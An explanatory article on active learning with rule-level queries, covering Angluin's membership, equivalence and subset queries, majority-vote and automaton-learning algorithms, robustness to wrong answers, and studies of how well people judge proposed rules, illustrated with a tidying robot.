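# Asking people to judge candidate rules instead of labelling single cases

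## What is a person asked when the question is about a rule and not a single case?

In supervised machine learning, a program infers a general rule from examples that people have labelled. A spam filter, for example, learns from messages that users have marked as spam or as wanted mail. The labels seldom settle the rule completely, because several rules may agree with every label so far and still disagree about messages that nobody has marked. In active learning, a branch of the field in which the program chooses what to ask, the program usually asks for another label, such as whether a particular message is spam. But the program can also show a person a whole rule and ask whether it is right, or show several and ask which one the person meant.

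Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) formally defines both kinds of question. A *membership query* asks whether one case falls under the unknown rule, and the yes or no answer is an *instance label*. An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed rule matches the unknown rule. The answer is either yes or a *counterexample*, a case on which the two rules differ.

### A robot and four rules

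Take a household robot that is learning to tidy. Its owner has shown it some red toys lying on the floor and told it to put them away. The owner has also shown it some things on tables, none of them red and none of them toys (a white mug, a green book), and told it to leave them. Four rules fit everything the owner has said:

- put away toys
- put away red objects
- put away objects on the floor
- put away toys on the floor

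An *instance*, or case, is one concrete input, which here means one object in one place. A *hypothesis*, or candidate rule, gives an answer for every instance, including those the robot has never encountered. These four hypotheses are short sentences, but a trained image classifier is also a hypothesis, as is a reward function, a formula that scores what the robot does. The *target* is the rule the owner has in mind. The *surviving hypotheses* are the ones consistent with every answer so far. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) uses the technical name for this set, the version space. The owner's examples are *underspecified data* because several hypotheses fit them equally well but differ on new instances.

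Three yes-or-no features (toy, red, on the floor) make eight kinds of object, and the owner has labelled two of them. On each of the other six the four rules disagree:

| Instance | Toys | Red objects | Objects on the floor | Toys on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red toy car on a table | put away | put away | leave | leave |
| Blue toy car on the floor | put away | leave | put away | put away |
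| Blue toy car on a table | put away | leave | leave | leave |
| Red sock on the floor | leave | put away | put away | leave |
| Red mug on a table | leave | put away | leave | leave |
| Grey sock on the floor | leave | leave | put away | leave |

Every row is a *distinguishing case*, meaning that either label the owner gives rules out at least one hypothesis. Some rows are more informative than others. In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) measure how informative a label is by how much it shrinks the version space. If the four rules are equally likely, a label on the red toy car on a table splits them two against two and gives one bit, the most a yes-or-no label can give. A label on the blue toy car on the floor splits them three against one and gives about 0.81 bits on average. Two well-chosen labels are enough to identify the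 rule. If the owner wants both the red toy car on the table and the red sock on the floor put away, the rule is "red objects". If the owner wants only the car put away, the rule is "toys"; if only the sock, it is "objects on the floor"; if neither, it is "toys on the floor".

One reason to ask about rules is that the four rules are only a selection. Three yes-or-no features allow 256 different rules, and 64 of those fit the owner's examples. Suppose the owner means "red toys", which is not on the list. The owner will want the red toy car put away and the red sock left alone, so the robot will settle on "toys" and collect the blue ones as well, even though both labels were correct. If the robot had shown the owner the sentence "put away toys", the owner would have had at least a chance to object.

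Real classifiers run into the same trouble. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) retell a story about an army neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the network had learned to detect brightness. That story may be a legend, but Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told them about a similar case in his own laboratory. A classifier identified insects on microscope slides very accurately by using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day the slides were prepared. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a wiki page on this problem, opens with a red strawberry, a red apple and a red cherry, set against a yellow carrot, which leaves it unclear whether the category is "red fruits"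 or "red objects". A person in the learner's position would probably just ask. Given the tank photographs, they could put a similar question in words, or make new pictures on which the possible meanings differ.

### When the learner invents the case

Making new pictures to ask about has a poor reputation, but in theory it is powerful. Suppose the target is a cut-off point between 0 and 1, and the learner may err on at most a fraction ε of instances. Random labelled instances help only when they land near the cut-off, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ε of them. A learner that picks its own questions can ask about the midpoint, discard half the interval and repeat, which takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. When ε is 0.001, that is about ten questions, compared with roughly a thousand random labels.

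For this simple target, the learner can pick its questions from a pool of real, unlabelled instances. A pool is no longer enough when the target is a straight line that divides a plane. In Wang and Dughmi's example, the pool lies along a convex curve, and for each point some line separates it from all the others. The learner may then have to ask about every point. If it can also ask about points off the curve, which nobody has observed, the number of questions falls back to the order of log(1/ε).

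Baum proposed an algorithm in 1991 that exploits this freedom. For a single flat boundary, it starts from one positive and one negative instance and asks about the point halfway between them. If the answer is positive, the boundary must lie nearer the negative instance, so the learner keeps halving the remaining stretch. Enough points found this way determine the boundary. The method did well as long as another program supplied the answers. Baum and Lang tested it on artificial networks; on the larger ones, backpropagation, the standard training method, had stalled after 150 hours of computing, fitting about 90 per cent of the training data. Freund and colleagues count those results as evidence that the algorithm works beyond the small networks for which Baum had a proof.

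Lang and Baum tried membership queries on handwritten digits, with people answering. The image halfway between a 5 and a 7, in pixel terms, is a blend of the two. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a random-looking blur, about which people gave very inconsistent answers. Freund and colleagues go further and say that many of the images contained no recognisable character.

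*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015), a master's thesis that quotes the original report, says that Lang and Baum had people scan through blends of two images with a mouse and click on one "right at the edge of recognizability", rather than label the blends one by one, as is usually told. Lang and Baum chose this method because they expected that flashing images on a screen and collecting typed labels would produce errors. The resulting classifier did worse than three standard methods that learned from additional real digits. It also did worse than a baseline that used no human clicks and drew the boundary midway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them. People's answers had therefore left the classifier worse off than no answers would have. Only a boundary drawn at a random angle through the midpoint did worse.

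Many researchers concluded that membership queries are useless in practice. Bary objects that finding the border between two digits is an unnatural task, that better-suited queries are easy to think of, and that the learner had no extra real examples, though the theory allows them. This is a good objection, because the experiment tested only one task with one interface. It shows that people cannot reliably place the boundary between a 5 and a 7. According to Angluin and colleagues, psychologists have found the same inconsistency at the edges of concepts generally. These findings are not evidence against queries about invented examples that any owner can picture and judge, such as a red toy car on a table.

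Several fixes still ask the person to label single instances, but change which instances are shown or which answers are allowed. Angluin and colleagues let the person answer "I don't know". Freund and colleagues draw real unlabelled instances at random, pick two hypotheses that fit the labels so far for each instance, and ask a person only when the two disagree. Bary allows invented instances that are very close to real ones, such as a sentence with one word changed.

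Noise is only part of the difficulty. *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a hypothetical learner that is meant to recognise tanks but relies on brightness instead. It shows its user meaningless fields of pixels of medium brightness. The user, who doesn't know what the learner is testing, correctly answers "not tanks", and the learner concludes that a picture must be quite bright to count as a tank. The correct answers therefore refine the wrong rule. The learner has to find out whether brightness is the right idea before it looks for the exact threshold.

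Angluin had already suggested a different remedy in 1988, before the digit experiment. She wrote that it seems reasonable to ask an expert to classify cases that a learning system generates, but that the system may have trouble producing, for example, a simulated X-ray of a possible tumour with exactly the features it has identified as relevant. Questions in a higher-level description language might then be more reasonable, and she named three. In a subset query, the system asks whether everything under a proposed description falls under the target: "Should I put away every toy on the floor?" In a superset query, it asks whether everything under the target falls under the description: "Is everything I should put away a toy?" In a disjointness query, it asks whether the description and target have nothing in common: "Should I leave everything that is on a table?" If the answer is no, the person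 supplies an exception. Image generators have since made artificial pictures much easier to produce, but it is still hard to make a convincing picture that varies only the feature in question.

### Five forms of question

If a learner could ask any question, it could halve the set of hypotheses each time. *Active classification with comparison queries* cites the digit experiment as a warning against allowing any question, because the question has to suit the person who answers it. The forms of question below differ mainly in how much work they leave to that person.

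An **equivalence query** asks a person to accept a rule or give a counterexample. The robot says it will put away every toy, and asks whether this is right and, if not, where it goes wrong. This is the most demanding of the five queries, because the owner must understand the rule, imagine its consequences around the house, and think of an exception with no object in view. If the target rule is "toys on the floor", the exception is a toy on a table, perhaps a model ship on display. An owner who doesn't think of the ship will say yes, which is a *false acceptance*, meaning agreement to a rule that is not the target.

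A proposed rule can cover cases it shouldn't or miss cases it should cover, which makes exceptions harder to find. In Angluin's poker example, the target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second, and the learner proposes "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". A pair of twos fits this rule but loses to a pair of jacks, while a queen-high hand doesn't fit it but beats a jack-high hand. Angluin doubted that experts would answer equivalence queries correctly. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment with 86 participants on a similar task, judging whether a written condition captures what a piece of code does.

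A person can be asked to **pick one of several rules**. The robot lists its four rules and asks which one the owner meant. A single answer can give two bits of information, as much as the two best labels combined. The owner has to understand all four rules and see how they differ, but doesn't have to search for exceptions to each one, because comparing the rules brings exceptions to mind. For example, seeing "toys on the floor" next to "toys" makes the owner think of toys on tables. The list needs a "none of these" option, because otherwise an owner who means "red toys" can't answer truthfully.

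Such lists can also come from ambiguous wording, without any labelled examples. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) turns an instruction to a robot in everyday language into several candidate specifications, written in a formal language for behaviour over time. The robot may pass through area A on its way to B under one reading, but must never enter A under the other. The system can show the user the formulas or the paths they would produce.

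Both forms require a rule that a person can read. If the hypothesis is a neural network with millions of parameters, there is no readable rule to show. In discussing learners that request counterexamples, Taylor and colleagues say that more complex systems may need more transparent hypotheses before people can work with them efficiently.

**A person can be asked whether one rule is useful.** The robot, for example, asks only whether "red" is a good sign that something belongs in the toy box. Bary describes text classifiers built on such questions, in which users mark single words as strongly indicative of a label or add their own words. A useful rule may have exceptions, so the owner doesn't have to find them all. This makes the question easier to answer, but the answer is weaker. If most toys in the house happen to be red, the owner can truthfully say yes, and that strengthens the hypothesis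 that will lead the robot to pick up red socks.

A person can be asked to judge an explanation. The robot picks up a red toy car and reports "because it is red", or shows a photograph with the part that drove the decision highlighted, and the owner says whether that is a good reason. Unlike with a written rule, the owner must work out the hypothesis behind the decision from the reason given for it. This is fairly easy with the words "because it is red", but harder with a highlight over the whole car, which fits "toys" and "red objects" equally well. The owner must also trust that the explanation describes what produced the decision.

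The robot can ask its owner to compare two contrasting cases. For example, it shows a red toy car on a table and a red sock on the floor, and asks which to put away. The owner doesn't need to understand any rule or search for anything. If the owner must choose exactly one, the answer separates "toys" from "objects on the floor", but an owner who means "red objects" wants both put away, and an owner who means "toys on the floor" wants neither. If "both" and "neither" are allowed, the owner is in effect labelling two single cases at once.

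A person who labels a case on which candidate rules disagree is still judging an instance, even though the learner uses the label to select a rule. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that works this way. It takes several candidate expressions, such as text-search patterns or access-control policies, computes concrete scenarios on which they differ, and asks the user to rate the scenarios. The user never needs to read an expression, and the ratings can also show that none of the candidates matches what the user wants.

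*Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) explores a limit of using examples to identify rules about sequences of events. Examples are easy to inspect and communicate, but a finite number of them cannot always single out one rule. Suppose the robot must decide between "put each toy away at some point" and "put each toy away within n minutes", where n could be any number. However many evenings the owner approves, each toy went into the box after some finite time, so a large enough n fits them all. No list of labelled evenings can rule out every deadline, but an owner who reads the two rules can say whether there is one.

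## How many equivalence queries does it take to find a rule?

In the worst case, a learner that proposes the rules on its list one by one must try almost all of them before it finds the target. If it can combine the remaining rules into a single proposal, the number of questions falls to about the logarithm of the number of rules on the list. Angluin proved both results in 1988, and they depend on specifying exactly what the person answers.

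She treats a rule as the set of instances it covers, and the type of query determines which counterexamples count. For a subset query, a counterexample is something the proposed rule covers and the target doesn't. For a superset query, it is something the target covers and the proposed rule doesn't, and for an equivalence query either kind counts. If the robot proposes "red objects" and the owner means "toys", a red sock is a counterexample for the subset query and a blue toy car is one for the superset query.

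The person may choose any valid counterexample, and Angluin counts a method as successful only if it works whichever one they choose. Her bounds therefore cover the case where the person always answers truthfully but gives the least useful counterexample every time.

### Proposing rules one at a time

Suppose a door opens to a single code of n bits, and each hypothesis has the form "this code and no other". There are 2ⁿ hypotheses. With four bits, the learner might propose 0110. An unhelpful person says no and offers 0110 as the counterexample, because the proposed rule says it opens the door and it doesn't. This rules out only that hypothesis. The person can keep doing this until one code remains, so the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries. That is 15 queries for four bits and 1,048,575 for twenty.

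Membership queries don't help, because a no to "Does 0110 open the door?" also rules out only one code. Subset and disjointness queries fail in the same way. But a single superset query is enough. If the learner asks whether 0110 covers every code that opens the door, a no must come with a counterexample, which can only be the right code.

The number is large because the learner may propose only rules from its own list. Angluin (1990) points out in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that the difficulty disappears if the learner may propose the empty rule, "no code opens the door", because the only possible counterexample is then the right code.

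Adding more kinds of question doesn't always make up for the restriction. Participants in a 1987 seminar at Santa Cruz constructed a class of N rules that can take N − 1 queries to learn, even when the learner may use all six of Angluin's query types. The instances are two special points, z₁ and z₂, together with x₁ to x_N and y₁ to y_N. Rule j covers z₁, x_j and every y except y_j. One proposal from outside the class would be enough to identify the rule. The set containing z₁ and all the y's differs from rule j only at x_j and y_j, so either counterexample reveals j.

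### Proposing the majority vote

Angluin's general strategy constructs such a proposal from any finite list of hypotheses. The learner proposes the rule that covers an instance whenever more than half of the surviving hypotheses cover it. If the person replies with a counterexample that the proposed rule covers, the target doesn't cover it, so more than half of the survivors are wrong about it. If the proposed rule doesn't cover the counterexample, the target does, so at least half of the survivors are wrong about it. Each counterexample therefore eliminates at least half of the survivors. After k counterexamples at most N/2ᵏ of the N original hypotheses survive, so log₂ N queries, rounded down, are enough. For the twenty-bit codes this gives at most 20 queries, but the first one is enough because the majority vote of single-code rules is the empty rule.

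In the robot example, the majority vote of the four rules is "toys on the floor". Three of the four rules cover the blue toy car on the floor, and none of the other five unlabelled kinds of object gets more than two votes. The owner's possible counterexamples remove different numbers of rules:

| Counterexample | What the owner wants | Surviving rules | Rules removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red toy car on a table | put away | toys; red objects | 2 |
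| Red sock on the floor | put away | red objects; objects on the floor | 2 |
| Blue toy car on a table | put away | toys | 3 |
| Red mug on a table | put away | red objects | 3 |
| Grey sock on the floor | put away | objects on the floor | 3 |
| Blue toy car on the floor | leave | red objects | 3 |

An owner who means "toys" could truthfully name either the red car on the table or the blue one. The blue car would identify the rule immediately, but the red car would leave two possible rules, so another query would be needed. The bound is two queries because the owner might name the red car.

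If the owner names the red car, the next majority vote covers only what "toys" and "red objects" both cover, so the robot proposes "red toys", a rule that was never on its list. An owner who had "red toys" in mind can now accept it. Labels on single cases could not have led the robot to this rule with the same four hypotheses. This is partly luck, because the same owner could have named the blue toy car on the floor instead. Then only "red objects" would have remained, and the robot would have stopped there.

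The saving also depends on having a restricted list of rules. Suppose the robot considers all 64 rules that fit the owner's two examples. Exactly half of them cover any given unlabelled kind of object, so each counterexample removes half and gives the robot the same information as a label for that kind. Six counterexamples are enough to find the rule, and so are six labels. The robot can learn about other kinds of object from a counterexample only if its hypotheses connect them.

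Littlestone showed in 1987 that some lists have faster strategies than the majority vote. Angluin's *Queries Revisited* (2001) surveys eight ways to measure a class of rules, which researchers have used to work out how many queries the class needs.

### When a person can read the proposal

For rules that list required features, such as "a toy and on the floor", the majority vote is easy to work out. The learner starts by requiring every feature and its opposite, which no object can satisfy. The owner objects that a red toy on the floor should go in the box, so the learner strikes out "not a toy", "not red" and "not on the floor". The owner then mentions a blue toy on the floor, and the learner strikes out "red". This leaves "a toy and on the floor", which the owner accepts. Angluin showed that the remaining requirements always form the majority vote of the surviving rules, so the learner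 doesn't have to store those rules one by one.

With n yes-or-no features, this procedure needs at most n + 1 counterexamples, because the first strikes out n requirements and each later one strikes out at least one more. Angluin's version also handles requirements with up to k alternatives, such as "red or on the floor", in at most (2n + 1)ᵏ queries.

For the same rules, a learner may need far more questions if it gets no counterexamples. Angluin calls a query *restricted* if the person answers only yes or no. With restricted equivalence queries, a learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions to find a rule that lists which of n features are required, even if it may also ask membership queries and restricted subset queries. For twenty features, that is more than a million questions, compared with at most 21 counterexamples. A person who can tell that a rule is wrong but can't give a counterexample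 is therefore of little help to this learner.

For richer kinds of rule, the majority vote may have no short description. In her 1990 paper, Angluin constructed classes in which every rule is short but the majority vote is not. Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024) also note in *Active Learning with Simple Questions* that a majority vote over an arbitrary set of examples can be arbitrarily complicated. The robot could always say "I will put away whatever at least 33 of these 64 rules tell me to put away". That rule is definite, but its owner could hardly check it without going through the objects one at a time. The logarithmic bound covers only the number of questions, not how long each one takes to understand.

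### Why automata need both kinds of query

Some rules concern sequences of events, such as "the last thing that happened to the front door is that someone locked it". This rule can be expressed by a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moves from state to state, and accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. The door rule needs only two states. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) gives an algorithm that finds any such automaton in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. The algorithm uses both membership and equivalence queries, and neither kind would be enough alone.

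The door code shows why membership queries fail. An automaton with n + 2 states can accept one n-bit code and nothing else. A learner that asks about codes one at a time may get "no" 2ⁿ − 1 times, even if it knows the number of states in advance.

A learner that uses only equivalence queries will eventually succeed, since it can propose every automaton in order of size. Angluin proved in 1990 that no such learner can do it in polynomial time. She called the obstacle *approximate fingerprints*. In certain large families of possible targets, every reasonably short proposal classifies some sequence differently from almost every member of the family. If the person returns that sequence as the counterexample, it refutes the proposal but eliminates only the few targets that agreed with the proposal on that sequence. With the door codes, the learner could avoid this problem by proposing the majority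 vote, but the majority vote of these families has no short automaton.

The proof is easiest to follow for rules made up of alternatives, such as "red and a toy, or on the floor and made of wood". Angluin showed that any rule with t alternatives over n features either accepts an instance that has at most √n of the features or rejects one that lacks at most about √n · log t of them. She then chose a family of targets, nearly all of which reject the sparse instances and accept the nearly complete ones. Whatever rule the learner proposes, one of these instances is therefore a counterexample that rules out few of the targets. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven assumption about computing, but it requires the learner to state its proposals in the same notation as the targets.

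Angluin's 1987 algorithm gets more out of each counterexample by following it up with membership queries. It keeps a list of beginnings of sequences, each of which takes the target automaton to a different state, and a list of endings, which tell those states apart. If the same ending turns one beginning into an acceptable sequence and another into an unacceptable one, the two beginnings must lead to different states. Both lists start with just the empty sequence. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, gives a version with these steps:

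1. Extend every listed beginning by every symbol. Use membership queries, with each listed ending attached, to find which listed beginning the extended one behaves like. If it behaves like none of them, add it to the list, and continue until every extension has a match.
2. Build an automaton with one state for each listed beginning, and propose it in an equivalence query.
3. Stop if the answer is yes. Otherwise, find the symbol in the counterexample at which the proposed automaton first loses track. To test a position, replace everything before it with the listed beginning for the state that the automaton has reached, and ask a membership query about the resulting sequence. The answer matches the counterexample's true label at the start and differs from it at the end, so repeated halving finds a point where it changes.
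4. Add the new beginning and the new ending that this point provides, and return to step 1.

Suppose the target rule accepts sequences of a's and b's in which the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The first proposal has one state and accepts nothing. The person gives *bbb* as a counterexample. A membership query on *bb* shows that the automaton was wrong to ignore the first b, so *b* becomes a separate state. The second proposal still accepts nothing, and the person can give *bbb* again. This time the membership queries uncover two more states, and the third proposal, with four states, is correct.

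Each counterexample adds at least one state, so learning an automaton with m states takes at most m equivalence queries. It also takes at most about m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n membership queries, where k is the number of symbols and n is the length of the longest counterexample. For a hundred states, two symbols and counterexamples of up to a thousand symbols, this comes to at most 100 equivalence queries and roughly 31,000 membership queries. The algorithm is efficient by the standards of complexity theory, but 31,000 questions about what a robot should do are too many to ask a person.

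A debugging system that Shapiro built in the early 1980s asks people a similar mixture of questions on a more manageable scale. It works on Prolog programs, which are sets of logical statements. When a user finds that a program has proved something false, the system traces the proof and asks membership queries, such as whether 3 is a member of the list [1, 2], until it finds the faulty statement. It can also ask whether a sorting procedure should give any result for [2, 1], and the user supplies [1, 2]. It never directly asks whether the program is correct. According to Angluin, Shapiro assumes that somebody will eventually notice any mistake.

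### Replacing the question with random cases

Angluin had doubts about experts' answers to equivalence queries, so she offered a substitute that needs only labels. The learner draws instances at random, obtains their correct labels, and compares them with the labels the proposed rule gives. The first instance where they differ is a counterexample. If there is none, the learner proceeds as if the expert had confirmed the rule.

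The number of cases follows from a short calculation. Suppose the proposed rule is wrong on at least a fraction ε of the instances that the learner might draw. The chance that q independent draws all miss the errors is at most (1 − ε)^q, which is no more than e^(−εq). A learner may test many proposals, and each test gives a bad rule another chance to slip through. Angluin therefore allows the first test a failure probability of δ/2, the second δ/4, and the i-th δ/2ⁱ, so that the total never exceeds δ. Setting e^(−εq) equal to δ/2ⁱ and solving for q gives the number of cases for the i-th test:

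qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule the learner finally accepts is wrong on less than a fraction ε of instances. Learning theorists call this standard *probably approximately correct*. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first test takes 74 labelled cases and the fifth takes 130. All five together take 510, or fewer if counterexamples turn up early. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises the first test to 369 cases.

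This standard is much weaker than finding the target. In the door-code example, a learner that sees a modest sample of random codes, none of which opens the door, can meet the standard by guessing that any code it hasn't seen is the right one. The resulting rule is useless because it accepts the wrong code, but if all twenty-bit codes are equally likely, it disagrees with the target on only two codes in about a million.

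The guarantee weights mistakes by how often they occur, so it gives little protection against mistakes on rare cases. Suppose the owner means "toys on the floor" and the robot proposes "toys". The only toy ever on a table is a model ship, which makes up one in 500 of the objects the robot meets. The wrong rule then passes a test of 74 random objects about 86 per cent of the time. This doesn't violate the guarantee, since an error rate of 0.2 per cent is well below 5 per cent, but misjudging the ship may be the only error that matters to its owner.

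The guarantee also covers only cases from the source the learner sampled. If a child starts displaying finished models on shelves, toys off the floor become common and the tested error rate no longer holds. The insect classifier that relied on bubbles in microscope slides would have passed a test on more slides from the same batches, because the bubbles would have been just as good a clue there.

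*Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) considers a question that limits where the person has to search for a mistake. The learner shows a sample of unlabelled instances together with its classifier, and the person returns one instance that the classifier gets wrong, if there is one. The owner would look over a row of objects that the robot has sorted and point to a mistake. The owner doesn't have to label every object or imagine one that isn't there, but can't point to the ship if it isn't in the sample.

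### Asking about a region of cases

Kontonis and colleagues study the *region query*, which falls between asking about a single case and asking about a whole rule. The learner describes part of the space of instances and asks whether everything in its pool that lies there has a given label. The person answers yes or no, without giving a counterexample. For a positive label, this is Angluin's subset query limited to a pool, as in "Do all the toys on the floor go in the box?", and for a negative label it is her disjointness query.

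Their main illustration is a straight boundary that separates positive from negative points on a plane. Asking for labels one point at a time may save no questions here, as with the pool along a convex curve. But two lines can always divide the points into four regions with about a quarter of the points in each. The unknown boundary can cross each line only once, so it misses at least one region, and all the points in that region share a label. The learner asks whether each region is all positive and whether it is all negative. This takes at most eight questions and labels about a quarter of the pool. The learner then repeats the process with the remaining points. A thousand points take roughly 200 questions, and a million take roughly 400.

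The method for general rules puts the pool of cases in order and goes through them one by one. It gives each case the label that most of the remaining hypotheses give it, and sets aside the hypotheses that disagree. It stops when the hypotheses that agree with all these labels make up between one and two thirds of the total. Two region queries then check the labels, one for all the cases labelled positive and one for all those labelled negative. If both answers are yes, the method keeps only the hypotheses that agreed with the labels. Otherwise, it eliminates them. Either way, it removes at least about a third of the hypotheses, while asking for the label of any one of these cases might have removed almost none.

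Kontonis and colleagues measure the complexity of the regions by their VC dimension, the largest number of instances that a family of sets can divide in every possible way. They show that for rules of VC dimension d, regions of dimension at most 6d are enough to label a pool of n instances with on the order of d log n questions. They also construct classes of rules for which regions of dimension below about d/3 would require far more questions, growing as a power of n, so keeping the number of questions low requires questions roughly as complex as the rules.

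A low VC dimension means that the learner can transmit a region in few bits, but an owner might still be unable to picture it. The general method relies on an ordering of all possible instances, and its regions are stretches of that ordering in which some hypothesis gives a particular verdict. For some kinds of rule, the regions are much easier to understand. When the target is a union of intervals on a line, the learner only has to ask about one interval at a time, for example whether every toy between 10 and 20 centimetres long goes in the box.

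People may also think of things that aren't in the learner's pool. An owner who hears "all the toys on the table" may remember a model ship the robot has never seen, and answer no. The general method assumes that the person considers only the pool, but the methods for intervals, boxes and flat boundaries still work if the person has a larger, unknown set in mind. In every version, the saving depends on a region being easier to judge as a whole than item by item. If the owner has to inspect all 250 objects in a quarter of the pool before answering, most of the saving is lost.

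### What survives wrong answers

A single wrong answer can make the majority-vote strategy fail. If the owner means "toys on the floor" but carelessly says that the red toy car on the table should go in the box, the robot deletes the correct rule and cannot recover it.

Angluin and colleagues analysed wrong answers to membership queries in 1997. In their model, an adversary chooses which instances get wrong labels, and the errors are *persistent*, meaning that asking again produces the same wrong label. Finite automata and decision trees remain learnable in polynomial time, provided the learner is allowed more time as the number and total length of the mislabelled sequences grow. The person's labels look like those of a slightly different target, such as "toys on the floor, except for these three objects". If a class's rules can include a short list of exceptions without becoming much larger,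 the class can describe both the real target and this distorted version, and the learner can use equivalence queries to find out which is real.

The result requires every answer to an equivalence query to be correct, which may not hold if Angluin's earlier doubts about experts were justified. The analysis shows that reliable judgments about rules can correct for unreliable labels, but it doesn't cover whether reliable labels can correct for unreliable judgments about rules.

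Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017), in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, allow wrong answers about the proposed rule. The person responds correctly with some probability p above one half, and otherwise the response may be anything, including a deliberate deception. They represent the possible rules as points in a network, with a link from one rule to another if a person could propose the second as a correction of the first. When the person responds correctly, any correction must lie on a shortest path from the proposed rule to the target. This condition holds automatically if the rules sort a fixed set of instances into two classes, since correcting one label always brings the proposal one step closer to the target. The person needn't know anything about the network.

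The learner proposes the point with the smallest total distance to all the surviving hypotheses. A correction can point towards at most half of them, because otherwise moving in that direction would reduce the total distance. So log₂ N proposals are enough when the answers are always right. For two-class rules, the proposed point is the majority vote. The same argument covers rankings that people correct by swapping neighbouring items. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the learner needs at most 21 corrections. However, no network satisfies the condition if people may swap any two items.

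To cope with errors, the learner reweights hypotheses instead of deleting them. It multiplies the weight of each hypothesis that agrees with the answer by p and the weight of every other by 1 − p. Suppose p is 0.9 and the owner rejects "toys on the floor" by naming the red toy car on the table. "Toys" and "red objects" then hold 45 per cent of the weight each, and the other two rules keep 5 per cent each, so a careless answer no longer eliminates the target. The learner next proposes the weighted majority vote, "toys that are red or on the floor", which is an odd rule to ask an owner to approve.

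The number of queries rises to about log₂ N / (1 − H(p)), plus smaller terms, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty in each answer. For about a million hypotheses, the number goes from 20 to roughly 38 when p is 0.9, 106 when it is 0.75 and nearly 700 when it is 0.6.

These figures assume that the person's errors are independent. In its last stage, the algorithm proposes each remaining candidate many times and accepts one if the person calls it correct at least half the time. With four candidates left, p at 0.9 and an overall failure probability of 0.05, it would ask about each one up to 19 times. This repetition corrects for slips, which rarely recur often enough to win a majority, but it doesn't correct the persistent errors that Angluin and colleagues studied. An owner who approves "put away toys" because the model ship didn't come to mind will probably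 approve it the other 18 times.

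## How reliably do people accept a correct rule and refute a wrong one?

When the robot says it will put away every toy and asks whether that is right, its owner may reject the rule when it is correct or accept it when it is wrong. Angluin doubted that experts would answer such questions correctly, but she didn't measure how often they make mistakes.

The two mistakes have different consequences. An owner who rejects a correct rule has to name a counterexample, and may notice while looking that there isn't one. Otherwise the owner names an object and gives it the wrong label, and the robot deletes the correct rule from its list. That is a serious error, but the questions continue, and later answers may contradict it. If the owner accepts a wrong rule, the robot stops asking questions and keeps that rule, and nothing else in the procedure would catch the mistake.

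### Checking a robot's rules in capture the flag

The most direct measurements come from two experiments with *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for rules about how quantities change over time. A rule might require a robot to stay at least two squares from an opponent throughout steps 0 to 20, and to reach a flag before step 20. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, collected 25 papers that described temporal logic as easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested this claim on anyone but its own authors.

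They then tested it on 62 adults, mostly volunteers from the general public, along with some researchers in formal methods, the field that uses such languages to prove facts about systems. Each participant saw 30 of 60 possible cases. Each case had a map for a game of capture the flag, in which the red players never moved, and a specification that limited what the blue team could do. Participants had to decide whether blue would win under every plan the specification allowed. They could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because some allowed plan let blue lose. Half of the 60 specifications were valid. Participants saw some as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, after practice questions with feedback on each format.

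This task is easier than a true equivalence query. Participants only had to look for a losing plan that the specification allowed, as in Angluin's subset query, and check that it allowed at least one plan. They didn't have to look for winning plans that it ruled out.

Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This is better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing at random among the three answers, but worse than the roughly 50 per cent they would have scored by answering "valid" every time.

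The format made no significant difference, although participants tended to prefer the English text. Unfamiliar symbols were therefore not the whole problem, which matters for robots that state their rules in words. Neither the length of the specifications (17 to 49 symbols) nor the depth of their nesting significantly predicted errors, though there was a slight trend in the expected direction.

Participants tended to answer "valid". They were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, by 0.82 standard deviations (a large effect), but wrong more often than right on specifications that let blue lose, by 1.12 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues do not give percentages for these effects, but if accuracy was 45 per cent overall and above 50 per cent on the valid half, it must have been below 40 per cent on the invalid half.

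The researchers suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. They found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula in a related language. Those participants did better overall, but had more trouble recognising sequences that broke the formula than sequences that satisfied it. They also had some training in the language and only two answers to choose from, so their higher scores don't by themselves show that single sequences are easier to judge.

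Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 participants who rated their familiarity at 4 or 5 out of 5 were very confident, and as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right. In the experts' defence, Siu and colleagues point out that people who work with specifications seldom check them by hand. But Siu told MIT News (2023) that each rule set was at most a paragraph of text, far shorter than any real system's.

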